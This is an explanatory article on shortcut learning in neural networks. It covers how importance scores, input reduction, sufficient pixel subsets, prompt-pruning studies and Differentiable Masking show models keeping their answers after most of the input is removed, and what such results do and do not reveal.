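# Why neural models fail to separate important from unimportant inputs: shortcut learning and the complexity of decision functions

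## What does it mean for a model to ignore most of its input?

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network learns rules that give right answers on familiar data but fail elsewhere. Researchers have found it in image recognition, question answering, robotics and language models. One common symptom is that the network gives the same answer after most of the input is deleted, including the parts a person would need. There are two contrasting explanations. The function the network has learned may be too simple to take in the evidence, or it may be so irregular that its output on such a reduced input means very little.

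*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the answer to each question is a span of an accompanying paragraph. One paragraph says that John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in 1899 for Tesla to develop a new lighting system, and that Tesla used the money for his Colorado Springs experiments instead. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", a 2017 model called the DrQA Document Reader answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Feng and colleagues then deleted unimportant words from the question one at a time until only "did" remained. The model still gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

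The paragraph was left intact, but only the word "did" remained of the question. The paragraph contains a date, a sum of money, an investor and a lighting system, each of which could answer some question containing "did". A person who saw only that word of the question would have no grounds for choosing among them, yet the model still gave an answer, with higher confidence than it had with the full question.

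A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A neural classifier computes a probability for every label. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. (DrQA similarly computes two probabilities for each position in the paragraph, one that the answer starts there and one that it ends there.) Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit a set of labelled examples, the training data. Developers keep other examples back as test data, usually by splitting one collection at random. Both parts then come from the same distribution, and such test examples are called in-distribution. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data, such as an X-ray from a hospital that supplied no training scans or a question that consists of the word "did".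 The network computes an output for these inputs too, because its decision function maps every possible input to an output, including many inputs that nobody considered during training.

### Scoring the words

The simplest way to score a word is to leave it out and look at the confidence. Let x be an input made of words x₁ to xₙ, let y be the label the model predicts for the whole of x, and let f(y | x) be its probability. With x₋ᵢ for the input without its i-th word, Feng and colleagues define the importance of that word as

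g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

A positive value means that removing the word lowered the model's confidence, and a negative value means that removing it raised the confidence. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied a similar score, the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, to a sentiment model. In the strongly positive review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", the word "bonehead" scored −0.82, so removing it made the correct label more likely.

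Leave-one-out scoring needs a separate run of the model for every word. The usual economy is to use the gradient. A network represents each word as a vector, its embedding eᵢ, and the gradient of the output with respect to eᵢ measures how steeply the output changes as that vector moves. Removing a word is roughly like shrinking its vector to zero, which to a first approximation changes the output by the product of the vector and the slope:

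g(xᵢ | x) ≈ eᵢ · ∂f(y | x)/∂eᵢ

One forward and one backward pass then give the scores of all n words. Feng and colleagues found that this approximation chose the same words to remove as the exhaustive search. But it is a local estimate, since the slope at the full sentence may not resemble the slope after half the words are removed.

Words also work together, so it helps to score sets of them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label, propose two scores for a set of words r, which they call a rationale. Write m for the model's confidence in the label it originally predicted:

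comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low value means that the rationale alone keeps the confidence nearly where it was. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that both formulas leave open how words are removed: by deleting them, replacing their vectors with zeros, putting a mask symbol in their place or hiding them from the network's attention mechanism. These methods produce different inputs, most of them out-of-distribution, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

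A hypothetical classifier labels the four-word review "a dull, lifeless film" as negative. The confidences below are invented for illustration.

| Input | Confidence in "negative" (invented) |
|---|---|
| a dull lifeless film | 0.95 |
| dull lifeless film | 0.95 |
| a lifeless film | 0.92 |
| a dull film | 0.93 |
| a dull lifeless | 0.96 |
| dull lifeless | 0.94 |
| a film | 0.55 |
| dull | 0.90 |

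Leave-one-out importance is 0.00 for "a", 0.03 for "dull", 0.02 for "lifeless" and −0.01 for "film". By this measure, no word matters much. If the rationale is "dull", its sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 (good) and its comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03 (poor). For a single word, comprehensiveness is the same as leave-one-out importance. If the rationale is "dull" and "lifeless" together, sufficiency is 0.01 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. Either adjective is enough to support the prediction when the other is missing, so only removing both shows how much the model depends on them.

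In practice, the scores are less clear-cut. DeYoung and colleagues tested a film-review classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model. They ranked the words in each review with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text. Averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, LIME's rankings scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. Ranking words by the network's attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match), but its comprehensiveness was only 0.129. DeYoung and colleagues therefore distinguish *plausible* rationales, which people find agreeable, from *faithful* ones, which the model actually relied on. A fragment that looks absurd to a reader, such as "did", is implausible but may still be faithful.

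### Shortcuts and artefacts

We can't establish from any of these scores that a model has gone wrong, because a good rule may also ignore most of its input. To do that, we need to define what the model was supposed to learn. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) provide a definition by sorting decision rules by how broadly they work. Their example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

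Most conceivable rules are useless. "Say star whenever there is a white pixel" fails at once, since moons have white pixels too. Some rules overfit, meaning they fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures of the same sort. Other rules, which Geirhos and colleagues call shortcuts, work on both the training pictures and in-distribution test pictures but fail when the pictures change systematically. The intended solution also works on the changed pictures.

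In a toy dataset made by Geirhos and colleagues, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so a network could classify the pictures equally well by shape, number of white pixels, or location. A standard network with three fully connected layers easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between location and category, its performance fell to random guessing, so it had learned to use location. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the right answer. The people who set the task intended the network to use shape, and a rule counts as a shortcut only if it differs from the intended one.

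Ignoring input is different from taking a shortcut. A rule that counts every white pixel uses the whole image and is still a shortcut, but an object classifier that ignores where the object sits in the frame works as its designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues reserve the term "excessive invariance" for the harmful case, where the output stays the same while features that people rely on change.

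A dataset artefact is a regularity that comes from how a dataset was made and that lets a model predict the label without doing the intended task. It is a property of the data, whereas a shortcut is a rule that a model learns. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. The token was the artefact, and the rule that used it was the shortcut. Cows on grass are a borderline case, because cows often stand on grass in real life and the regularity doesn't come from careless data collection. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use a wider term, "shortcut opportunity", which also covers natural regularities. Models do not always use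 these opportunities. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used location in the star-and-moon data, though the regularity would still have been there.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes the difference between a correlation in the training data and a model's reliance on it, for robot policies that act on camera images and a verbal instruction. Let T be the instructed task, U the visual information the task needs, Z an irrelevant visual cue and A the action. In the training data, task and cue have positive mutual information, I(T; Z) > 0, meaning that each helps to predict the other. A model that relies on the cue instead of the instruction has the policy π(A | U, Z) rather than the intended π(A | U, T). To find out which policy a robot follows, the experimenter changes the pairing. If task 1 always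 came with cue 1 in training, and task 2 with cue 2, the test presents task 1 with cue 2. A policy that then attempts task 2 has taken the shortcut.

Other work uses the term more loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes the field for using its main terms informally. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) apply "shortcut" to the correlation in the training data itself. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a correlation in the data does not prove that a particular model relies on it.

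### Enough, unused, unusable

Discussions of cases like the Tesla question tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a fragment of the input is *enough*, which concerns what the model does with the fragment. The second is that the rest was *unused*, which concerns the computation on the full input. The third and strongest is that the rest was *unusable*, meaning that the network could not have used it whatever else the input had contained.

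The invented review shows the difference between a word the model can use and one it does use. "Dull" alone is enough, with a confidence of 0.90. "Lifeless" is also usable, since it raises the confidence for "a film" from 0.55 to 0.92, but the table doesn't show whether the network used it when both adjectives were present. The network may add up the evidence from both and reach a ceiling, or the first adjective may settle the prediction before the other has any effect. Similarly, the Tesla case shows that "did" and the paragraph are enough, but not whether "spend" and "money" contributed when they were present.

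Ablation means removing or disabling something to see whether the output depends on it. All the scores above rely on ablating the input, which directly shows whether a fragment is enough to produce the output. If confidence falls when part of the input is deleted, the output depends on that part, at least compared with whatever replaced it. An unchanged output shows little about whether the model uses the deleted part.

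*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a method for testing what information a model's internal activations contain. Researchers record a trained model's activations at some layer, then train a second, usually small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from them. For instance, a probe might predict parts of speech from the activations of a sentiment model. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about parts of speech, but the sentiment model may not use that information.

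*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed experimentally that a probe can detect information that is no help to the model in its task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained models on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help to tell the labels apart, and then probed for tense. For the simplest model, which just sums word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the training data had mixed tenses and 50% for chance. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors. In a separate comparison on the full training data, starting from random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%. These networks were simple even for 2020, but one clear case is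 enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe finds in it.

A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret, because the information may be absent or may be present in a form too complex for a small classifier to extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists "low accuracy, therefore not encoded" among the misuses of probing. A network's design provides the safest grounds for calling information unusable, as with location and the convolutional network.

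To find out about use, one has to intervene on the inside. Li and colleagues already did so in 2016 by setting hidden units to zero. A more selective method, amnesic probing, first trains a probe for a property and then deletes what the probe found. If h is the vector of activations and w the direction along which the probe reads the property, the edited vector is

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and the rest of the network runs on h̃. If performance falls substantially, Barez and colleagues explain, the deleted information was contributing, provided that the edit removed nothing else of value. If performance holds, the network may still have used the information and merely had a second copy or another route. Li and colleagues ran into this kind of redundancy with GloVe, a set of ready-made word vectors. One of the 50 dimensions dominated almost every task they tried. They removed it and retrained,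 and a different dimension took over; both turned out to track word frequency. With the two of them gone, the retrained models spread their reliance over most of the remaining dimensions and performed as well as before.

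## How little of the input is enough to keep a model's answer?

The fragment "did" in the Tesla example is what remained after a process that Feng and colleagues call input reduction. Most methods for explaining a prediction highlight the words with the highest importance scores. Input reduction instead removes the words with the lowest scores and checks whether the prediction stays the same. If the scores reflect what the answer depends on, the last few words left should be ones a reader would also pick.

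### Reducing a question word by word

The algorithm takes a trained model and one input:

1. Run the model on the full input and note its prediction.
2. Score every remaining word with the gradient formula given earlier.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. Run the model on the shortened input. If the prediction is the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, restore the last word and stop.

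The model only has to repeat its original prediction, whether right or wrong, so its accuracy on the reduced inputs equals its accuracy on the originals by construction. In SQuAD, it must select exactly the same span of the paragraph.

Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can lead to a point where any further deletion changes the prediction, even though a different order of deletions would have removed more words. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once and considers the k lowest-scoring words for deletion. They set k to 5, since larger values gave comparable results, and shrank the beam for short inputs. With L words left, the beam size is max(1, min(5, L − 3)), so the search considers five candidates for deletion when at least eight words remain and only one when four or fewer remain.

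They ran the search on three tasks with two-part inputs and shortened only one part of each. In SQuAD, they shortened the question and left the paragraph whole. In SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, they shortened the second sentence (the hypothesis) and left the first (the premise) whole. In VQA, a dataset of questions about images, they shortened the question and left the image unchanged. All three models dated from 2017.

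According to one SQuAD paragraph about two American football teams, the Panthers practised at San Jose State's facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. DrQA, the reading-comprehension model from the Tesla example, answered "Stanford University" at every step below.

| Question as the model received it | Confidence in start of answer | Confidence in end of answer | Next word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
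| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

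The question becomes unanswerable at the first deletion, because without "Broncos" it could be about either team. Yet "Broncos" had the lowest score in the full question, and deleting it barely changed the model's confidence. The confidence finally fell when "Where" was deleted. DrQA chooses the span with the highest product of the two probabilities, and that product was 0.80 for the full question, 0.84 for "Where did practice Super?" and 0.20 for the last line. The algorithm accepted the last deletion because it checks the prediction, not the confidence. The final fragment therefore keeps the answer but isn't a sufficient subset at any high confidence threshold.

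In one SNLI example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model labeled the pair "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.977. It kept that label when the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", a word that the premise plainly supports, though its confidence fell to 0.706. A drop that large was not typical. Across each dataset, the models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA.

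Feng and colleagues used crowd workers to test whether the fragments still contained enough to justify an answer. For each task, they sampled 200 examples that the model had answered correctly, then gave one group the original versions and another the reduced ones. In a separate comparison, workers saw the original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one from random deletion, and chose the version they preferred.

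| Task | Human score on originals | Human score on reduced inputs | Share preferring input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The SQuAD scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. The other figures are percentages. The models answered all of these examples correctly, both with the full input and with the fragment.

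People's accuracy drops sharply on SQuAD, VQA and the entailment pairs, and on the entailment pairs it is worse than a random choice among three labels. It drops only slightly on neutral pairs, perhaps because people naturally answer "neutral" when a fragment gives them too little information to decide. The comparison with random deletion is weaker evidence. Workers were almost evenly split between the two kinds of fragment, which suggests that the surviving words looked arbitrary to them, but any two fragments may look equally arbitrary when only one or two words remain. Feng and colleagues got similar results when they reduced single-part inputs from sentiment analysis and a quiz game.

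### Sufficient sets of pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran a comparable search on image classifiers, this time with a floor under the confidence. Let f_c(x) be the probability that a network gives to class c for image x, and let x_S be the same image with every pixel outside the set S masked. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set S for which

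f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold such as 0.99 and c is the class the network predicts for the whole image. Masking means replacing a pixel with the mean value over all images. The remaining pixels keep their original colours and places, whereas deleting a word closes the gap in a sentence.

Carter and colleagues find the subset by backward selection. They mask each remaining pixel in turn, permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the confidence least, and repeat. The subset is made up of the last pixels to be masked, using only as many as it takes to bring the confidence up to τ.

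The procedure is slow. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels, and ranking them all takes about 525,000 runs of the network. An ImageNet photograph, at the 299 by 299 pixels that the Inception v3 network takes, would need about 4 billion runs. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore estimated each pixel's effect from the gradient, as Feng and colleagues had done for words, and masked a batch of pixels at each step. The sets this faster method finds are still sufficient, but they may be larger than those from the exhaustive search.

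On CIFAR-10, three standard convolutional networks needed less than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 50, to stay at 99% confidence. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9.14% on average to stay at 90% confidence. Many of the ImageNet pixels lay outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza, they were along the edge of the plate and on the table behind it, and in a photograph of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

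Carter and colleagues also kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 test image, again by backward selection. One of the networks, ResNet18, classified 94.76% of these fragments correctly, compared with 95.17% of the full images, and its average confidence in the predicted class was 0.016 higher on the fragments. The accuracies are close partly because the search picked pixels that preserve the network's prediction. When the 5% was chosen at random, the same network's accuracy fell to 10.08%, which is chance level for ten classes, so accuracy depends on which pixels are kept. New networks trained only on the selected fragments also did well, which suggests that the fragments reflect regularities in the dataset as well as quirks of one network.

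People classified these pixel subsets poorly. Four participants labelled 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had recognised with at least 99% confidence, first with 5% of the pixels visible, then 30% and then 50%. At 5%, their mean accuracy was 19.2%, compared with roughly 94% for people who see whole images. This is still above chance, presumably because colour helps to narrow down the class, as a patch of blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of visible pixels. The sample is small, but the gap of about 75 points at 5% is far larger than the variation between participants (a standard deviation of 4.8 points).

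For all three CIFAR-10 networks and at every confidence threshold, the subsets were smaller for images that the network misclassified than for images it got right. This is surprising because the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, so fewer pixels should have been removable before the confidence fell below the threshold. The same pattern appeared on copies of the test images with added noise or blur. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that small, meaningless subsets are associated with real mistakes and are not just a quirk of the method, although the correlation doesn't show that relying on few pixels caused the errors.

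### Shortening the prompts of language models

Much of the recent evidence comes from attempts to find out which parts of a prompt matter or to save money with shorter prompts, which usually cost less because language model providers charge by the token. Researchers differ in what they count as keeping the answer. Some require identical text, while others accept an equivalent output, a similar one or any correct answer.

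Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, set the strictest condition, requiring the model's continuation to stay exactly the same. They let a model continue unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, then pruned each prompt. At each step, their algorithm tries deleting each token on its own and randomly picks one of the deletions that leave the continuation unchanged. It stops when no such deletion remains. With Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the prompts averaged 39 tokens and lost 23.8 of them, or 61%. The continuations averaged 8.4 tokens, so pruning had to preserve much more than a single label. With five other open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, the prompts lost between 54% and 63% of their tokens by the same calculation.

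Much of what pruning removed was small words, punctuation and modifiers. In one prompt that ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", pruning removed "the Government for", and the model still continued "of which would come from the Treasury". Pruning almost never removed the final token, since the continuation has to follow from it. The order of the remaining tokens also mattered. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled them, the new continuations had almost nothing in common with the old ones.

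The 61% figure may be too high for prompts in general. The Pythia-6.9B sample contained only 208 prompts because Rakotonirina and colleagues kept only those for which a second algorithm could find an "evil twin", a string of ten mostly nonsensical tokens that triggers the same continuation. Continuations that such a short string can trigger may be unusually easy to obtain.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a few-shot prompt, which teaches a task through worked examples. The prompt showed how to turn two requests for a Python function into numbered constraints and a logical formula. They shortened it with delta debugging, an algorithm programmers use to find the smallest input that still crashes a program. The algorithm cuts the text into segments and tests each segment alone, then the text without each segment. If one of these shorter texts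 works, the algorithm continues with that text; otherwise, it cuts the current text into smaller segments. A text "worked" if the model produced the same formulas as before for two new pairs of requests, and did so again on a second run.

Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each run at two randomness settings, an average of 65.3% of the example's 1,749 characters could be removed while keeping the model's answer. The share ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Notes on how the two requests relate lost the most, at 72.6% of their characters, while labels such as "P1" lost 42.6%. The two largest models allowed the deepest cuts, but size did not reliably predict how much could be removed, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model allowed more than the 24-billion-parameter Mistral. In ten fresh runs without randomness, four of the six models reproduced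 the original output every time. These results come from a single example and two test cases from one kind of task.

Larger reductions are possible when a model may rewrite the prompt instead of deleting from it. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models write 60 open-ended prompts averaging 128 words, on subjects from mathematics to personal relationships. A model then condensed each prompt using three methods: direct rewriting, a search that generates new versions from the best earlier ones, and training by reinforcement learning. The condensed prompts were between 4% and 25% of the original length. The search reached 4%, or about five words, with Llama 3.1 8B.

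Juston and colleagues compared the answers before and after with BERTScore, which measures how closely the word vectors of two texts match, and got averages between 0.88 and 0.90. These averages are hard to interpret without a score for answers to unrelated prompts, because raw BERTScores tend to bunch in a narrow band near the top of the scale. Two answers on the same topic may also score high even if they give different advice. A five-word prompt can't include the personal circumstances that a 128-word one describes, so some answers have probably become more generic. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may miss such differences.

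### Which tasks break first

Accuracy on questions with known answers is a firmer test. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) used it in *FRUGALPROMPT* for three tasks (sentiment classification, commonsense questions and mathematical problems) but not for their fourth, summarization. They ranked the tokens of each prompt with a small BERT model, kept the top 80, 60 or 50% in their original order, and passed the result to one of five larger models: two sizes of Llama-3, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. Unlike the searches above, this method fixes the amount of text in advance and doesn't check whether the answer stays the same.

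As controls, they also kept a random half and the lowest-ranked half, using the strongest model for each task. The table shows accuracy under GlobEnc, one of their two ranking methods.

| Task and model | All tokens | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, o3-mini | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.886 | 0.626 |
| Commonsense questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.880 | 0.827 | 0.713 | 0.625 |
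| Mathematics, o3-mini | 0.961 | 0.332 | 0.058 | 0.014 |

As tokens are removed, performance falls much sooner on mathematics than on the other tasks. Even with 80% of the tokens kept, o3-mini's score fell to 0.724. Summaries held up better. With half the tokens, their word overlap with reference summaries fell by 3 to 15% for most models, though by about 40% for GPT-3.5. This difference probably arises because the verdict appears many times in a film review, whereas each number usually appears only once in a word problem.

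Some of the loss comes from deleting the wrong tokens. When LLMLingua-2, a compressor trained on texts that GPT-4 had shortened, kept 80% of the tokens in mathematics problems, o3-mini still scored 0.920, so these problems also contain some unnecessary tokens. On sentiment, o3-mini scored 0.641 with the half of the input that DecompX, the second ranking method, rated most important. It scored higher with a random half (0.893) and even with the half DecompX rated least important (0.696). A small model's importance scores evidently don't always identify the tokens that affect a larger model's answer.

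In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) deleted words by grammatical class instead of by score. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and reading. (They also list GPT-5.4, but the version they give is an August 2025 release of GPT-5.) Their filter has four levels, and the fourth keeps at most 15 of the words left by the third. The table shows the first three levels applied to an invented problem.

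| Level | What the filter keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | Everything | Tom gives 3 of his 12 marbles to Ann. How many marbles does Tom have left? |
| Telegraphic | All but articles, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modal verbs | Tom gives 3 his 12 marbles Ann. How many marbles does Tom have left? |
| Keywords | Nouns, verbs and numbers | Tom gives 3 12 marbles Ann marbles does Tom have left |
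| Nouns | Nouns and numbers | Tom 3 12 marbles Ann marbles Tom |

A person can solve the telegraphic version and probably the keyword version. The answer to the noun version could be 9, 15 or something else, because it no longer shows who gave what to whom.

Accuracy fell as the filter became stricter, and on some benchmarks it ended in single digits. The telegraphic level alone reduced accuracy considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.71 times as high when it read the full question and had to answer in telegraphic style as when it read the telegraphic question. If that ratio compares average accuracies, its accuracy on telegraphic questions was at most about 37%. The four commercial models also wrote slightly longer answers to telegraphic questions, by 0.1 to 18 tokens on average, which made three of them more expensive to run.

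These losses are surprisingly steep compared with those of Raiyan and colleagues, and the set-up may explain part of them. A program extracted each answer with a fixed text pattern, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could count as an error. Adeyemi and colleagues also lowered the limit on answer length as they shortened the question, from 400 tokens for the full version to 300 for the telegraphic one and 20 at the strictest level, which left the model less room to work out an answer.

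### Redundant words and necessary ones

A short fragment that preserves a model's answer is troubling only if it lacks information the answer requires. Raiyan and colleagues illustrate their method with a review that says the movie was good and the writer liked it very much, which they reduce to "movie good liked much". A person would also judge the review positive from those four words, so the rest is redundant and a model can reasonably do without it. By contrast, "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is only one word shorter than the original question, but the answer depends on the missing word.

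The amount removed is therefore a poor measure of the fault, which depends on whether a person could answer from what remains. Feng and Carter both report tests of this, but the prompt studies do not. Still, most of the prompt studies' results look like harmless redundancy. Alfageeh and colleagues cut the worked example and left the new requests whole. Juston and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to preserve the core meaning. Rakotonirina and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences, which have no correct continuation, so the deleted words could not have been necessary for one. The collapse in mathematics is even evidence against the idea that language models generally neglect what they need, because their answers changed when necessary words and numbers disappeared.

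The results on commonsense questions are harder to explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking still answered 62.5% of them correctly from the lowest-ranked half of the tokens, and 71.3% from a random half, which must often have left out important words. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the test questions were in the model's training data. But they accept that it could also have relied on general knowledge, clues in the answer options or any informative words that remained, and that only newly written or privately held questions could distinguish between these explanations.

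## Does a sufficient fragment show that the model ignored the rest?

Imagine a classifier that labels a film review "positive" if it contains "excellent" or "superb", and "negative" otherwise. It labels "an excellent cast and a superb script" as positive with a confidence of 1. If someone deletes "excellent", nothing changes because "superb" is still there, and the same happens the other way round. Each word is a minimal sufficient subset on its own. The measures described earlier give misleading results for this review:

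| Measure | Result | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out importance of either word | 0 | Neither word affects the label |
| Input reduction | One word remains, for example "superb" | The classifier ignored "excellent" |
| Comprehensiveness of "superb" | 0 | The label doesn't depend on "superb" |
| Sufficiency of "superb" | 0, the best possible score here | "Superb" alone produced the label |

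The label changes only when both words go.

Two programs could implement this rule. One reads from left to right and stops at the first match, so it never reaches "superb" in this review. The other counts every occurrence of the two words, including "superb", and checks whether the total is above zero. Both programs give the same output for every possible review, so no experiment that deletes words and records the output can show whether a program used "superb".

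### Hindsight bias

A search for a sufficient fragment starts from the prediction, which the network did not have while processing the input. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, call the resulting error hindsight bias. The search may find that the network could have made the same prediction without a particular word, but the network may have had to process that word before its activations showed that it was unnecessary.

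They demonstrated this with a small recurrent network that reads a sequence of digits and decides whether one digit occurs more often than another. Suppose the question is whether 8 occurs more often than 1, and the sequence is 8 3 1 8 5 1 8. The answer is yes, since there are three 8s and two 1s. It is still yes if only a single 8 remains, because one 8 is more than no 1s. An exhaustive search reduced every test sequence to a single digit in this way. But the network was right on more than 99% of the test sequences, so it must have counted both digits. Looking for a single 8 would give the wrong answer for a sequence with one 8 and four 1s.

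Differentiable Masking, the alternative that De Cao and colleagues propose, bases the choice of tokens on the network's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer:

1. Run the trained model on the full input and record its hidden states.
2. Feed the hidden states up to a chosen layer into small classifiers, one per layer, that output 1 (keep) or 0 (drop) for each token. A 0 from any of them drops the token.
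3. Replace the dropped tokens with a learned baseline vector and run the model again.
4. Train the small classifiers and the baseline vector to drop as many tokens as possible while the output stays close to the original.

If xᵢ is the vector of token i, zᵢ is the decision to keep or drop it, and b is the baseline vector, the model's second run receives

x̂ᵢ = zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)b

Training minimizes the total number of tokens kept across the dataset, subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m, where D measures the difference between the original output y and the new output ŷ, and m is the largest difference allowed. The small classifiers receive no input from layers above the chosen one. They also have to work for every example in the dataset, so they can't exploit a coincidence in one input, as a separate search for each input can.

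In the digit task, Differentiable Masking kept all the digits when given only the input vectors. After the next layer, which combines each digit with the query, it kept only the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues could work out the correct importance scores for this layer, because the hidden states of the queried digits were clearly separate from the others and the rest of the network had to count the queried digits. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 at most, to measure how far each method's scores were from the correct ones. The exhaustive search scored 0.27 and Differentiable Masking scored 0.00.

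In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020), Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov ran a similar test on a network that compares the numbers of differently coloured edges in a graph. Exhaustive search kept no irrelevant edges, but it kept only 16.7% of the relevant ones. Masking trained across the dataset found all the relevant edges, with a precision of 98.8%. Masks fitted to each example separately found only 26.2% of them, so most of the improvement came from learning one rule for many examples.

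De Cao and colleagues also studied how a 24-layer BERT model answers the question of where the Broncos practised. Exhaustive search deleted the whole question and kept little more than the answer. This is unsurprising because a model that must select a span from the text has almost no choice when only the answer is left. Differentiable Masking kept the words of the question, the words "practice" and "practiced" in the passage, and the names that could have been the answer. The hidden states did not show that one wrong candidate, "Santa Clara Marriott", was dispensable until after 13 to 16 layers.

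On the SQuAD validation set, Differentiable Masking used the model's higher layers to choose which tokens to drop. It could drop over 95% of the tokens, and the model still gave its original answer about 90% of the time or more. A small fragment can therefore be sufficient even when the network has processed the whole text to find out which words it needs. However, as with probing, it may be possible to tell from the hidden states that a token is dispensable even though the network still uses it.

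### Inputs the model never trained on

A reduced input may also be unlike anything in the training data. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score a word, an experimenter replaces it with the placeholder symbol MASK and records the change in the model's confidence. Since each input has only one word, every score compares the model's output for that word with its output for MASK alone. The sentiment data never included MASK, so the output for MASK depends largely on the random initial weights, the training settings and whatever the model had learned before the sentiment training.

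As a made-up example, suppose two training runs produce models that both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Replacing the word with MASK lowers this probability to 0.90 in one model and 0.20 in the other. The importance of "good", measured as the drop in probability, is then 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. Hase and colleagues call such scores "socially misaligned" because people expect them to reflect what the model learned from its data.

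They accept that when any one trained model's confidence drops after an experimenter replaces part of the input, the replacement caused the drop. So the one-word question "did" really does lead DrQA to answer "Colorado Springs experiments". But we can't tell from this whether the model learned from its training data that the other words were unimportant.

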